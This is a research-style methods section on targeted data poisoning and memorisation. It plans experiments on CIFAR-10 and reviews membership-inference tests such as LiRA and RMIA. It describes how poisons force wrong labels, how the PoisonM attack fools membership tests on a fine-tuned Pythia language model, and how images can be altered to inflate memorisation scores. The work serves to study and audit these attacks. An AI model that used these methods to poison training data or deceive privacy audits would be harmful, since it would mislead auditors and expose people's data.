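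Wei and colleagues argue that attacks using wrongly labelled poisons rely on memorisation, because networks memorise randomly labelled examples to minimise their loss. Feature collision on a fixed extractor is similar, even though the poison's label looks right to a human. A network trained without the poison gives it the target's label, while a network trained on it gives it its own label, so its memorisation score is close to 1. The poison also changed the answer on the target in all 1,099 runs, so its influence on the target is close to 1 as well. Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 0.4 in ordinary data almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from one session, and the poison is a near-duplicate of the target in the features that reach the last layer. The effect can also be very specific to one image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target horizontally,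 feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time.

Gradient matching is harder to describe as memorisation. Its poisons are slightly altered pictures of their own class, and a network that had never trained on one of them would probably label it correctly anyway, which would put each poison's memorisation score near 0. The network may instead generalise from hundreds of pictures to a slightly wrong version of the class that includes the target.

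In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest subset of 500 poisons that still made the attack succeed. For networks trained from scratch with gradient matching, it was 8%, or about 40 images, compared with around 90% when only the last layer was trainable. The results are mixed on whether the network memorises these effective poisons. One might expect examples that a network can fit only by memorising them to have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and the effective poisons had neither. But within a few epochs their gradients had moved away from those of the rest of their class, as the gradients of outliers do.

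Measuring each poison's own memorisation score and its influence on the target with the label y′ would show whether the wrong label is a side effect of memorising the poisons. An experimenter could train several hundred networks, each with a random half of the poisons, and compare the networks that had a given poison with those that did not. Removing one poison at a time would not work, because the others would still make the attack succeed. If the poisons with the most influence on the target also have high memorisation scores, the wrong label is a side effect of memorising them. If their scores are near 0, the network has learned the label in some other way. The experimenter should also check how networks trained without any of the poisons label them, because poisons that resemble one another can keep each other's scores low, as near-duplicate texts do.

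Estimating influence from gradients takes much less compute than retraining but can give misleading results here. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that an attack's targets stand out because unusually many training examples strongly influence the model's answers on them. However, common estimators rank training examples low when the network fits them confidently, and so miss influential poisons. Their corrected estimator often found every poison without flagging any clean example.

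These measurements would show whether the network memorised the poisons, but not whether poisoning can make it memorise the target. To test that, the experimenter would add the target's correctly labelled record to half of the training sets. Clean-label poisons might then work better than mislabelled copies of the target. A mislabelled copy has the same input as the record but a different label, so a network cannot fit both. Clean-label poisons are altered pictures of other objects and do not contradict the record in this way, so a network with enough capacity could fit the record and every poison.

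If gradient matching made 90% of out-models give a consistent target the wrong label, and nearly all in-models still fit the target's record, the target's memorisation score would rise from about 0 to about 0.9. Even for the consistent planes, with a success rate of 47%, the gain would be well above the 0.25 threshold. None of these attack experiments tried this. Chen and colleagues came closest, but they made their clean-label poisons by feature collision, which seldom works on networks trained from scratch. Their result therefore does not show what gradient matching would do.

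## Choosing targets, poisons and control groups

Whether mislabelled copies raise a target's memorisation score depends on label counts that neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues published. An experiment on CIFAR-10 with small networks and existing methods could provide these counts.

### Four kinds of training set

In what they call a four-world audit, Liu and colleagues independently vary whether the training set contains the target's own record and whether it contains near-duplicates of the target. They train fresh networks for each condition and keep the rest of the data and the training procedure fixed. This test uses the same design, with poisons in place of the near-duplicates.

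| | Target's record left out | Target's record included |
|---|---|---|
| No poisons | p_out(0) | p_in(0) |
| k poisons | p_out(k) | p_in(k) |

Fit gain and misclassification gain compare the two cells on the left, and memorisation gain uses all four.

The memorisation score with poisons is the accuracy of poisoned in-models on the target minus that of poisoned out-models. Suppose poisoned in-models are right 70% of the time, poisoned out-models 10% and clean out-models 97%. The correct score is 0.60, but using the clean out-models instead gives −0.27. A negative score on an ordinary target is a sign that someone has compared poisoned in-models with clean out-models.

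The experimenter sets aside 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as targets and another 4,250 for the control groups. Each network trains on the remaining 45,500, a random half of the targets and any poisons assigned to its group. Tramèr and colleagues instead randomised the whole dataset, which left each network with only half of the images. Smaller training sets raise memorisation. When *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cut CIFAR-10 to a tenth of its size, the most common memorisation score rose from about 0 to about 0.1. With the same 45,500 images in every training set, scores should stay close to those for the full dataset.

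### Choosing the targets

A target has to come from the training images, since half of the networks must train on it. To choose among them, the experimenter trains 128 clean networks, each on a random 70% of the training set, and saves the label each network predicts for every image after each epoch. About 38 of the 128 networks train without any given image. Feldman and Zhang also used 70% subsets, to keep the training sets large while leaving each image out often enough.

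These runs provide a memorisation score and a consistency score for each image. Consistency is the share of networks trained without the image that label it correctly, averaged over all epochs. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* used consistency to predict which test images resist poisoning.

The two measures overlap, because a record's memorisation score is roughly one minus the share of out-models that label it correctly at the end of training. Hardly any images are therefore both consistent and highly memorised. Images with scores near zero still differ in how early and how steadily networks learn them, which affects how easily an adversary can force a wrong label.

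The images with the most room for memorisation gain differ from those that are easiest to misclassify. A typical image with a clean score of 0.02 can gain up to 0.98. An image that out-models (those trained without it) get right only 40% of the time already scores about 0.6, so it can gain at most 0.4. The second image is much easier to misclassify, because networks classify it inconsistently even without poisons. A sample of mostly such images would make misclassification look easy and memorisation look hard to increase. The sample should therefore include both kinds, with separate results for each.

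| Group | Clean memorisation score | Out-models without poisons | Targets | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Below 0.1 | Right from early in training | 80 | Memorisation gain, and the hardest test of misclassification |
| Late | Below 0.1 | Right at the end, but unsteady before | 80 | Memorisation gain, and an easier test of misclassification |
| Intermediate | 0.1 to 0.5 | Sometimes wrong | 40 | Checking whether the gain shrinks as the clean score rises |
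| Hard | Above 0.5 | Usually wrong | 50 | Fit gain |

The experimenter should look at every candidate before accepting it, because a target's label must be correct and many high-scoring images are mislabelled.

Near-duplicates are harder to spot. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found 286 CIFAR-10 test images with near-duplicates in the training set, none of them exact copies. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) counted any two pictures of the same object in the same pose as near-duplicates and found about 800 affected test images, or 8% of the test set. In the 2019 study, a network made no errors on the test images with near-duplicates, while its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%.

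If a target has a duplicate in the training set, removing the target would change little, because the network would learn its label from the duplicate. The sign of this is an odd-looking picture that models trained without it nearly always classify correctly. Searching the training set for each target's closest neighbours and inspecting them by eye should catch most duplicates.

Each target also needs a wrong label, y′, which the experimenter draws at random and keeps for every run. Some draws are useless because clean networks already give the target that label, as they did for about one in eight pairs in the 2026 study of targeted attacks. If clean out-models give y′ more than, say, 5% of the time, the experimenter should draw another label but keep the image, because dropping it would remove the targets that networks find difficult.

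### Poisons and controls

Five groups of networks train on the same background data and targets, and differ only in what the experimenter adds for each target at dose k.

| Group | Added for each target | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No poisons | Nothing | The networks would have memorised the target anyway |
| Mislabelled copies | k copies of the target labelled y′ | None, since this is the attack itself |
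| Correct copies | k copies of the target labelled y | Repeating the picture raises the score, whatever the label |
| Unrelated mislabelled copies | k copies of a dissimilar image from the target's class, labelled y′ | Wrong labels anywhere in the class make networks rely more on individual records |
| Ordinary extra images | k correctly labelled images of class y′ | The effect comes from a larger training set, more training steps or more records labelled y′ |

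The control with unrelated copies matters because Chen and colleagues made a whole class easier to detect by mislabelling many of its images. At small doses, this control will probably show no effect, because Tramèr and colleagues added up to 4,000 mislabelled copies without making untargeted records easier to detect. Adding extra images probably has little effect either. When Liu and colleagues added ordinary images of the target's class, membership advantage changed by −0.03, and when they added random images, it changed by −0.05. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

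Correct copies should reduce the score to about zero, so they test the experimental setup as well as serving as a control. Only the intermediate and hard targets can show this drop, because the scores of steady and late targets are already close to zero. If the drop does not appear in the intermediate and hard targets, something is wrong with the code or the records.

A sensible range of doses is 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16. Most are small because kernel regression predicts that the record decides the label at only a single dose, and that the effect is strongest for targets where that dose is 1. Chaudhari and colleagues also gained nothing by allowing more than four copies. The doses of 8 and 16 are there to show the score falling again and to test targeted misclassification fairly.

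Clean-label poisons don't fit this scheme because 250 targets with 500 poisons each would need 125,000 poisoned images, more than twice the size of the dataset. They need runs with one target each. Training 16 poisoned in-models and 16 poisoned out-models for each of 20 targets would take 640 runs, and the clean networks from the main test could serve as the comparison.

### Many targets in each run

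Training 64 in-models and 64 out-models separately for each of 250 targets would take 32,000 runs for a single group. Each network can instead serve all the targets if the experimenter flips a coin for each target to decide whether to include it in that network's training set. After 128 runs, every target has been in about half of the training sets. Feldman and Zhang also used random subsets, with 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100. They estimated that measuring every record in a dataset of 50,000 separately, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, would take millions of runs.

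The coin flips must be independent so that the in-models and out-models for one target contain, on average, the same mixture of the other targets. A difference between them must then come from the target's own record. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to a randomised trial in which participants affect one another, as when vaccinating some people protects others. The experiment still estimates the record's effect, averaged over which other records happen to be present.

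Privacy auditors have extended the idea to a single network. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, include or exclude many records by independent coin flips, train once, and count how many flips they can guess from the trained network. This method is too weak for ordinary targets. In *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026), a test of one CIFAR-10 network at a false-positive rate of 5% identified 22% of the mislabelled images in its training set but only 5% of the ordinary ones, which is no better than guessing. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) lists interference between the inserted records as one of three reasons why one-run audits fall short.

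Interference is strongest between similar records. For linear regression, Dagréou and colleagues prove that adding one record changes the loss on another in proportion to a measure of similarity between the two inputs, adjusted for the rest of the data. The change is therefore zero when that measure is zero, much as in the kernel regression formula for side effects. When they altered their inserted images to make them less alike in the network's features, interference fell about tenfold and the share of members they detected rose from 11% to 31%.

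Experimenters studying ordinary photographs can't alter them like this, but they can choose targets that are unlike one another. For example, they can reject any candidate that is among the 100 nearest neighbours of a target already chosen.

### Why accuracy needs separate runs

Coin flips determine which targets' records are in the training set, but every poisoned network trains on the poisons for all 250 targets. At 16 copies each, that is 4,000 poisons, or about 8% of the training set. Any fall in test accuracy is their combined effect, and dividing it by 250 would give only a guess at the effect of one target's poisons. Steinke and colleagues reported that their inserted records lowered accuracy by less than 5%. That may be acceptable in a privacy audit, but it could be up to ten times the half-point margin this test allows.

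General damage could also distort the memorisation score. If 4,000 wrong labels make a network worse overall, it will misclassify more of the images it did not train on, and this alone lowers p_out. The group with unrelated mislabelled copies shows how much of the effect comes from general damage.

The claim, however, concerns an adversary with one target, so the experimenter needs a second set of runs where each network receives the poisons for only one target. Training eight poisoned networks for each of 32 targets (eight targets from each group in the sample) takes 256 runs. Another 64 clean networks provide the comparison. If half of the poisoned networks for each target also train on its record, there will be 128 in-model answers and 128 out-model answers across the 32 targets. These should agree with the results for the same targets in the main test. If the memorisation gain is clearly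 smaller in the single-target runs, the targets or their poisons were interfering with one another in the main test.

### How many runs

Testing one dose takes 640 runs, with five groups of 128 networks each. The group without poisons can be reused for every dose, so each further dose adds 512 runs, and testing all six doses would take 3,200.

To save compute, the experimenter first finds a suitable dose for each target, as the adversary would, and then runs the full comparison once on new networks. In the search, the experimenter trains 32 networks per dose on mislabelled copies and picks the dose at which each target's label depends most on its record. In the main test, each target receives its own dose, and the three control groups that add images use the same number.

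| Stage | Networks | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for targets | 128 clean | 128 |
| Dose search | 6 doses × 32 | 192 |
| Main test | 5 groups × 128 | 640 |
| Single-target runs | 32 targets × 8, plus 64 clean | 320 |
| Total | | 1,280 |

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, experiments that trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 took up to 1 hour 40 minutes each, which may include the time to make the poisons. At that rate, 1,280 runs would take about 2,100 hours on one graphics processor, or eleven days on eight. Making mislabelled copies needs no computation, so the runs would probably take less time than this.

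With 64 in-models and 64 out-models in each row of the design, the standard error of one target's memorisation gain is at most 0.125, which is too large to judge most targets individually against a threshold of 0.25. The standard error of the average gain over the 160 steady and late targets would be about 0.01 if their errors were independent. All the targets share the same networks, so their errors are not quite independent, but the average should still be precise enough.

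A much smaller pilot could use 48 random training images, most of which will be typical because CIFAR-10 scores cluster near zero. It would test no poisons and one, two or four mislabelled copies, with 32 networks for each of these four conditions, or 128 runs in total. Again assuming independent errors, the standard error of the average gain would be at most about 0.04, small enough to tell a gain of 0.25 from none.

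The pilot would also show whether in-models can still be right more than half the time with one mislabelled copy. This is possible in kernel regression but impossible under the formulas of Chaudhari and colleagues. If in-models cannot do this, the remaining budget would be better used on clean-label poisons, or on mixtures of correct and mislabelled copies like those that work on nearest-neighbour classifiers.

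### Other networks, datasets and training recipes

Results from one network on one dataset are weak evidence for a general claim. Changing the network may affect the attack's success more than the choice of targets. Feldman and Zhang found strong correlations between the sets of CIFAR-100 images that different architectures memorise, so the same targets should remain useful. But when the 2026 study of targeted attacks switched to a VGG-13 network, gradient matching succeeded only 9% and 22% of the time on the most consistent images, for two choices of wrong label, compared with 97% and 78% on images of middling consistency.

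The effect of suppressing memorisation on test accuracy can depend more on the dataset than on the architecture. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* found that suppression lowered accuracy for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 but raised it for a vision transformer on ImageNet. Suppression also lowered accuracy for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the dataset caused the difference.

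CIFAR-100 is not an ideal second dataset, because networks already memorise much of it. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* found that the number of classes affects memorisation more than the number of images does. With the same number of training images, average memorisation scores were above 0.4 on CIFAR-100 classes and below 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The traffic signs that Chaudhari and colleagues used leave more room for poisoning to increase memorisation, because networks trained without poison hardly memorise them.

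At least one replication should change the training recipe. Most recipes randomly flip and crop images, so the network already trains on many altered versions of each record. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding heavily altered pictures of the target changed membership advantage by −0.24 without flips and crops, but by only −0.08 with them. A run without flips and crops would show whether the effect of mislabelled copies also depends on the recipe.

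When Liu and colleagues moved to another dataset or architecture, they used 64 clean networks and 32 for each kind of added record. A replication at that scale that tests only mislabelled copies takes 96 runs.

Replications can also test how much the adversary has to know. The experimenter runs each replication twice, first with the doses chosen on the original network and then with doses from a new search on the new network. If the attack works only with the new doses, the adversary must know the victim's architecture or training recipe. This knowledge affects only the dose when the poisons are mislabelled copies, but in gradient matching it affects the poisons themselves. Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching poisons often failed when the victim used a different architecture.

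### Errors that can pass for results

Reusing the screening scores as the baseline would make chance variation look like a memorisation gain. Some images score low in screening partly by luck, so their scores will rise towards the average in new networks even if nobody poisons anything. The baseline has to come from the group without poisons because the same rise appears there.

*Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) measured 100 inserted records in five training runs each, using its own memorisation measure. For the same record, the result was positive in some runs and negative in others. Training only one network per condition would hide this variation. If changing only the seed changes the sign of the effect, the experimenter needs more runs before drawing any conclusion.

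**Freezing most of the network to save time.** Feldman and Zhang tried training a network once on all the data, then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This completely failed to detect memorised examples because the frozen layers had already learned from every record, including those left out of a given subset. In a poisoning experiment, this error produces clean scores near zero for hard targets, which should have high ones.

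If p_in is close to zero at every dose tested, the doses were too high, as 16 copies probably were for the picture of a ship. A memorisation score near zero then doesn't show what smaller doses would do.

**Giving the copies of one target different wrong labels** weakens the attack, as Tramèr and colleagues found. If p_out falls sharply but the share of answers equal to y′ barely rises, the labels were usually inconsistent, often because the code drew a new one for each copy.

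## Measuring how far the target is memorised

The most direct way to measure how far a target is memorised is to count correct labels from the trained networks. Suppose 45 of 64 poisoned in-models label the target correctly, but only 6 of 64 poisoned out-models do. The memorisation score with poisons is then 45/64 − 6/64 = 0.61. If all 64 clean in-models and 62 of 64 clean out-models are right, the score without poisons is 0.03, and the memorisation gain is 0.61 − 0.03 = 0.58.

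A share p measured on N networks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). This is largest at p = 0.5, where 64 networks give 0.0625. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a memorisation score, which uses two shares, has a standard error of at most 0.09. A gain uses four shares, so its standard error is at most 0.125. At that maximum, one target's gain must reach about 0.50 before its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the threshold of 0.25. Shares closer to 0 or 1 have smaller standard errors. In the example, the standard error of the gain is 0.07 and the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.72.

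The formula fails when every network agrees, because it gives an error of zero. Networks that are right 95.4% of the time would still give 64 correct answers out of 64 about once in 20 attempts. Single targets therefore need an interval designed for proportions near 0% or 100%, such as the Wilson interval.

### One set of runs for many records

The method that Feldman and Zhang used to score whole datasets makes each run serve every record:

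1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing m of its n records.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For a given record, separate the networks that trained on it from those that did not.
4. Subtract the share of correct answers in the group without the record from the share in the group with it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other record, using the same networks.

They prove that the mean squared error of each estimate is at most

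1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + ½e^(−pt/16)

where p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. The last term covers the risk that too few subsets contain the record, or too few omit it. For their 4,000 runs on 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, the bound allows a typical error of 0.035. It is a cautious bound, and the formula for shares gives at most 0.017. For the 128 networks used to screen targets, the same formula gives at most 0.10, which is good enough for sorting images into groups.

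The estimate is close to Feldman's score but averages over random subsets, so it measures how much the record matters to a network trained on 70% of the data. With subsets of half the data, it comes close to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides credit by averaging each contributor's effect over all possible groups. Usynin and colleagues report an argument against using Shapley values for memorisation: leaving one record out of an otherwise fixed dataset supports a causal statement about that record, whereas the Shapley value also reflects its interactions with other records. In the poisoning test the difference is slight, because only the 250 targets vary between training sets.

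### The likelihood-ratio test

Counting labels throws information away. If a record raises a network's confidence in the correct label from 51% to 99%, the label does not change. Membership tests use the confidence itself, and most of the experiments with mislabelled copies relied on one called LiRA, short for likelihood-ratio attack. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it. For a single target it works as follows:

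1. Train in-models and out-models.
2. Take each model's confidence p in the correct label and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the in-models' values and another to the out-models' values.
4. Compute the same value for the model under test, and divide the height of the in-curve at that point by the height of the out-curve.
5. Classify the target as a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

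The conversion in step 2 is needed because raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1, while the converted values follow a bell curve fairly well. Fitting the curves takes only four numbers per target, two averages and two spreads. Carlini and colleagues could therefore train 400 times fewer models and still match an earlier method that assumed no particular shape. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* gives a practical rule from the original experiments, which is to estimate the spread separately for each target with at least 64 models and to use one common spread with fewer. The dose search has 32 networks per dose, so the common spread applies.

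Fitting separate curves for each target matters because some pictures are harder than others. An older test classified any record with a low loss as a member. On a CIFAR-10 network it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the images with the lowest 1% of losses were members, because many were just easy pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members and the older test found none, although their overall accuracies were 63.8% and 59.4% respectively. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also concludes that setting the threshold for each record greatly improves membership inference.

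There is also an "offline" version, which takes less compute because it needs only out-models. It estimates how rarely an out-model would be as confident as the model under test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of the full version. It saves no compute in a poisoning experiment, which has to train in-models anyway to count their labels.

### When labels and confidence disagree

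The simplest label-only test has a true-positive rate of p_in and a false-positive rate of p_out, and the memorisation score is p_in minus p_out. A test that best uses the model's full output must do at least as well at some threshold. A record with a high score is therefore detectable, but a detectable record may have a score of zero, as the picture of a ship probably did.

The invented targets below show how much the measures can differ. The calculation assumes that confidences follow bell curves on LiRA's logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and last targets and 2 for the middle one. A label counts as correct when the confidence is above 50%.

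| Target (invented) | Typical in-model confidence | Typical out-model confidence | Memorisation score | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 99.99% | 99% | 0.00 | 0.999 | 94% |
| Depends on the record | 74% | 26% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2% |
| Wrong either way | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.999 | 95% |

The middle target is the only one whose label the networks memorised, yet LiRA barely detects it at a low false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend low rates because identifying even a few people in a medical dataset with near certainty is a breach of privacy. The memorisation score measures something else. An adversary could pass the 0.25 threshold for memorisation gain while the detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate stayed close to zero, so a low detection rate does not refute the claim.

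The detection rate also depends on the choice of membership test, a choice that label counts do not require. RMIA (2024), a newer test, divides the model's confidence on the target by the average confidence of comparison models. It does the same for many other records and counts how often the target's ratio is larger by a set factor. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that newer tests such as RMIA can find more members than LiRA when comparison models are scarce, but do not outperform it once there are more than 128. Liu and colleagues compared the tests on the same networks, using their 24 most exposed CIFAR-10 targets with no records added. At a false-positive rate of 1%, RMIA found 9% of members, LiRA found 17%, and a version of LiRA that also looked at 16 altered copies of each target found 24%.

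Other tests besides LiRA also flag different records from run to run. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* cites an experiment on six leading tests. For most of them, two runs shared fewer than 40% of their flagged records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Rankings of records by likelihood ratio were steadier than the flagged sets. An experimenter should therefore report results for groups of targets chosen in advance, not just for the targets that a test flagged.

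### False-positive rates of one in a thousand

With 64 out-models, the lowest nonzero false-positive rate measurable on a single target is 1/64, or 1.6%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% requires pooling targets. The 250 targets and 64 out-models give 16,000 trials, of which about 16 should be false positives at that rate. Because of chance variation, a count of 16 is compatible with true rates from about 0.06% to 0.16%. Some privacy studies report a rate of 0.001%, but 16,000 trials are too few to measure it, since only 0.16 false positives would be expected.

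*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that pooling creates. A single threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% across all targets gives that rate only on average, so some targets may contribute nearly all the false positives and others none. In the paper's experiments, pooling raw LiRA scores overstated the average detection rate. The paper proposes rescaling each target's values before pooling by subtracting the mean of its out-models' values, dividing by their standard deviation, and flipping the sign if in-models score lower than out-models. Every target then has the same false-positive rate at any threshold, as long as the values are normally distributed. With only 64 models, this method gave a result close to the average found by measuring each target separately with 4,096 models.

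An average true-positive rate still hides the extremes. Jälkö and colleagues note that *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* found single records with a true-positive rate of 99.9% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the population average was 4%.

They also identify a bias that comes from drawing every training set from the same pool. Networks that each train on half of a fixed pool share many records, so their outputs vary less than those of networks trained on fresh samples. This makes the in-curve and out-curve look narrower and easier to separate than they would to an outsider who does not know the dataset. As a simple correction, they divide the measured spread by √(1 − N/N₊), where N is the size of each training set and N₊ is the size of the pool.

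That correction would be badly wrong here. Each network trains on about 45,625 of 45,750 original images, so the formula would widen the curves 19-fold. It assumes that all variation comes from the choice of data, but in this design nearly all of it comes from the random seed. Jälkö and colleagues found that the simple correction overshot on census data too, and they offer a version that separates the two sources of variation. The memorisation score needs no correction, because Feldman defined it for one fixed dataset. The detection rates should carry a note that they apply only to this training set.

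Because all the targets share the same networks, one badly trained network may mislabel dozens of them at once. A correlation of only 0.05 between the errors of any two targets would raise the standard error of the average gain over the 160 steady and late targets from 0.01 to 0.03.

A crossed bootstrap allows for this, and Liu and colleagues used one. The experimenter resamples both the targets and the networks with replacement, then recomputes the average gain. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling the networks accounts for the shared errors, and resampling the targets accounts for chance in the choice of these 160 images, which can matter more. If true gains vary between targets with a standard deviation of 0.3, the choice of images adds 0.024 to the standard error.

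### Comparison models need the same poisons

When Liu and colleagues added mislabelled copies, a test calibrated on clean networks missed most members, because it could not distinguish the effect of the record from the effect of the poisons. They state that a threshold calibrated on clean out-models limits false positives among those models, but not among models that trained on something similar to the record.

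News sites often print slightly different versions of the same article, because agencies syndicate them. Liu and colleagues took 200 articles with natural near-duplicates from CC-News, a collection of news pages, and fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, a mid-sized language model. They calibrated LiRA at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, using models trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates. When they applied it to models trained on the near-duplicates but not the article, it labelled 99.70% of the absent articles as members of the training set.

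Without near-duplicates, a positive result was about 62 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, but with them it was equally likely for both and so carried no information. General miscalibration does not explain this, because a simpler test set to a nominal false-positive rate of 5% produced 1.2% on articles without near-duplicates. Removing the closest near-duplicates and retraining did not help, since the less similar ones that remained still caused false-positive rates of 92% to 99%. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the article caused a rate of only 10%, against a nominal 5%.

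The same error can affect the group with correct copies in the poisoning test. On CIFAR-10, when targets had eight near-duplicates, a test calibrated on clean networks labelled 61% of members and 59% of non-members as members. Calibrating on networks with the same near-duplicates lowered both figures to 11%. This removed most of the false alarms, but the test still could not distinguish members from non-members.

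Comparison networks for a poisoned target should be trained on exactly the same copies, with the same wrong label and at the same dose, because an approximate match can push the false-positive rate well above its nominal level. In a text experiment with eight near-duplicates per record and a nominal rate of 5%, the actual rate was 70% when the comparison models were trained on one of the eight, 19% when they were trained on two, and 6% when they were trained on four. The experimenter should also set each threshold on one set of networks and measure the error rates on another.

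### Tests and scores that an adversary can fool

Near-duplicate news text can unintentionally mislead membership tests. PoisonM, the attack in *What Really is a Member?*, is designed to mislead them, and it can make members look like non-members or non-members look like members.

The paper allows several definitions of a member. Under the loosest, a text is a member if the training data contains something close to it, such as a text that shares a run of seven tokens (the words or word fragments the model reads). To make a non-member look like a member, PoisonM starts with a text close to the target and swaps tokens until it no longer counts as close, while keeping the model's internal response to it nearly the same. To make a member look like a non-member, PoisonM replaces the close text in the training data with one that barely counts as close and otherwise has little in common with the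 target.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on 100,000 background texts and 500 test texts (the members), and held out another 500 test texts (the non-members). They used one poison to hide each member and ten to make each non-member look like a member. Under the seven-token definition, the AUC of the strongest test, which compares the model with a reference model, fell from 0.647 to 0.089. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the test usually ranks non-members above members.

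Under the strict definition, where only an exact copy counts, the AUC fell from 0.625 to 0.022. The optimisation was hardly necessary here, since poisons made by changing the case of some letters in the target lowered the AUC to 0.036. These poisons are near-duplicates, like those that come from news agencies, but added deliberately by an adversary.

The accompanying theorem gives an upper limit on the sum of a test's advantage over guessing on clean data and its advantage on poisoned data. The limit measures how imperfectly the poisons imitate the texts they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, the limit is zero, so a test that beats guessing on clean data must do worse than guessing on poisoned data by at least the same margin. In most of the experiments on one of the two datasets, the reference-based test was the best before poisoning and the worst after it.

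A laboratory experiment avoids this problem if every comparison model is trained with the poisons. If an experimenter instead trained only one poisoned model, a rise in the target's membership score on a standard test would not be evidence that the model had memorised the target's record.

Memorisation scores themselves can also be manipulated. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) consider a market where a platform pays more for records that influence a model more, so sellers profit from high scores. Their most effective attack treats an image as a matrix of numbers, computes its pseudoinverse (a generalisation of 1/x to matrices), and rescales the result to ordinary pixel values. The image keeps its label but is no longer recognisable.

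Memorisation scores were estimated with 100 networks. On MNIST, natural images averaged 0.01 with a VGG-11 network, and ten altered images scored 0.62 higher. On CIFAR-10, natural images averaged 0.23, and ten altered images scored 0.43 higher. With 1,000 altered images, the increase shrank to 0.20 on MNIST and 0.09 on CIFAR-10, probably because the altered images resemble one another, so a network trained without one of them can learn its label from the rest. Test accuracy did not fall significantly.

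This does not show that an adversary can force memorisation of a chosen example without lowering accuracy, because the seller writes the record whose score goes up. The rest of the data doesn't predict the label of a meaningless image, so out-models get it wrong from the start, as they did with the random-pixel keys of Bouaziz and colleagues. The adversary in the claim has to raise the score of someone else's record without changing it, even if the rest of the data already predicts its label.

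If the target changes along with the poisons, the experimenter can confuse the effects of the two. The experimenter should fix each target's pixels and label before making any poisons and check that they are identical in every group. High memorisation scores for the poisons are not evidence that the model has memorised the target.

### Cheap substitutes for retraining

Several measures are meant to identify memorised records from a single training run. Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the input's pixels change. Learning speed averages the network's confidence or correctness on a record over the epochs of training. An influence function uses calculus to approximate how removing a record would change a trained network. On clean data, some of these measures correlate well with memorisation scores; Do and colleagues cite a strong rank correlation for learning speed.

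Usynin and colleagues point out that curvature, gradient size and measures of difficulty do not estimate a record's influence on itself. For example, a picture can be hard to fit because it is blurred, without being memorised. Influence functions do estimate this influence, but they rest on mathematical assumptions that deep networks violate. In several studies their estimates agreed poorly with the results of retraining, and the agreement appeared to get worse in larger and deeper networks. Usynin and colleagues therefore prefer retraining when it is feasible.

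Poisoning can also break the correlation that justifies these substitutes. One popular shortcut estimates the memorisation score as 1 − p_out, which is accurate only when p_in is close to 1, and mislabelled copies lower p_in. In the example at the start of this section, the shortcut would give 0.91 instead of 0.61. If there were so many copies that both kinds of network always misclassified the target, it would give 1 when the true score is 0.

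Learning speed fails in a similar way, because a target surrounded by mislabelled copies is learned slowly or never, whether or not its own record is in the training set. Curvature probably has the same problem, since it reflects contradictory labels at one input, among other things. The images that Do and colleagues altered also raised the proxies based on curvature and learning speed, so a high value can come from an odd input as easily as from a difficult label.

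Retraining only the last layer, a shortcut that did not work for Feldman and Zhang, was 720 times faster than full retraining. But it found only 38 CIFAR-100 records with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. Proxies are still useful for choosing candidates on clean data before any poisoning, but they should not be used to judge whether the poisoning worked.

### What to report

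Label counts should decide whether the memorisation score rose, with confidence-based measures alongside them to show effects that labels miss.

| Figure to report | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| For every target, dose and group, the number of in-models and out-models that answer y, y′ or another label | All three readings of the claim follow from these counts |
| The average and spread of the converted confidence in each group | They reveal influence that does not change the label |
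| AUC for each target, and the pooled true-positive rate at 1% and 0.1% after rescaling each target | They allow comparison with published membership tests |
| Crossed-bootstrap intervals for all averages | They allow for shared networks and for the choice of targets |
| Which poisons the comparison networks contained, and which networks set the thresholds | Without this, nobody can interpret a detection rate |

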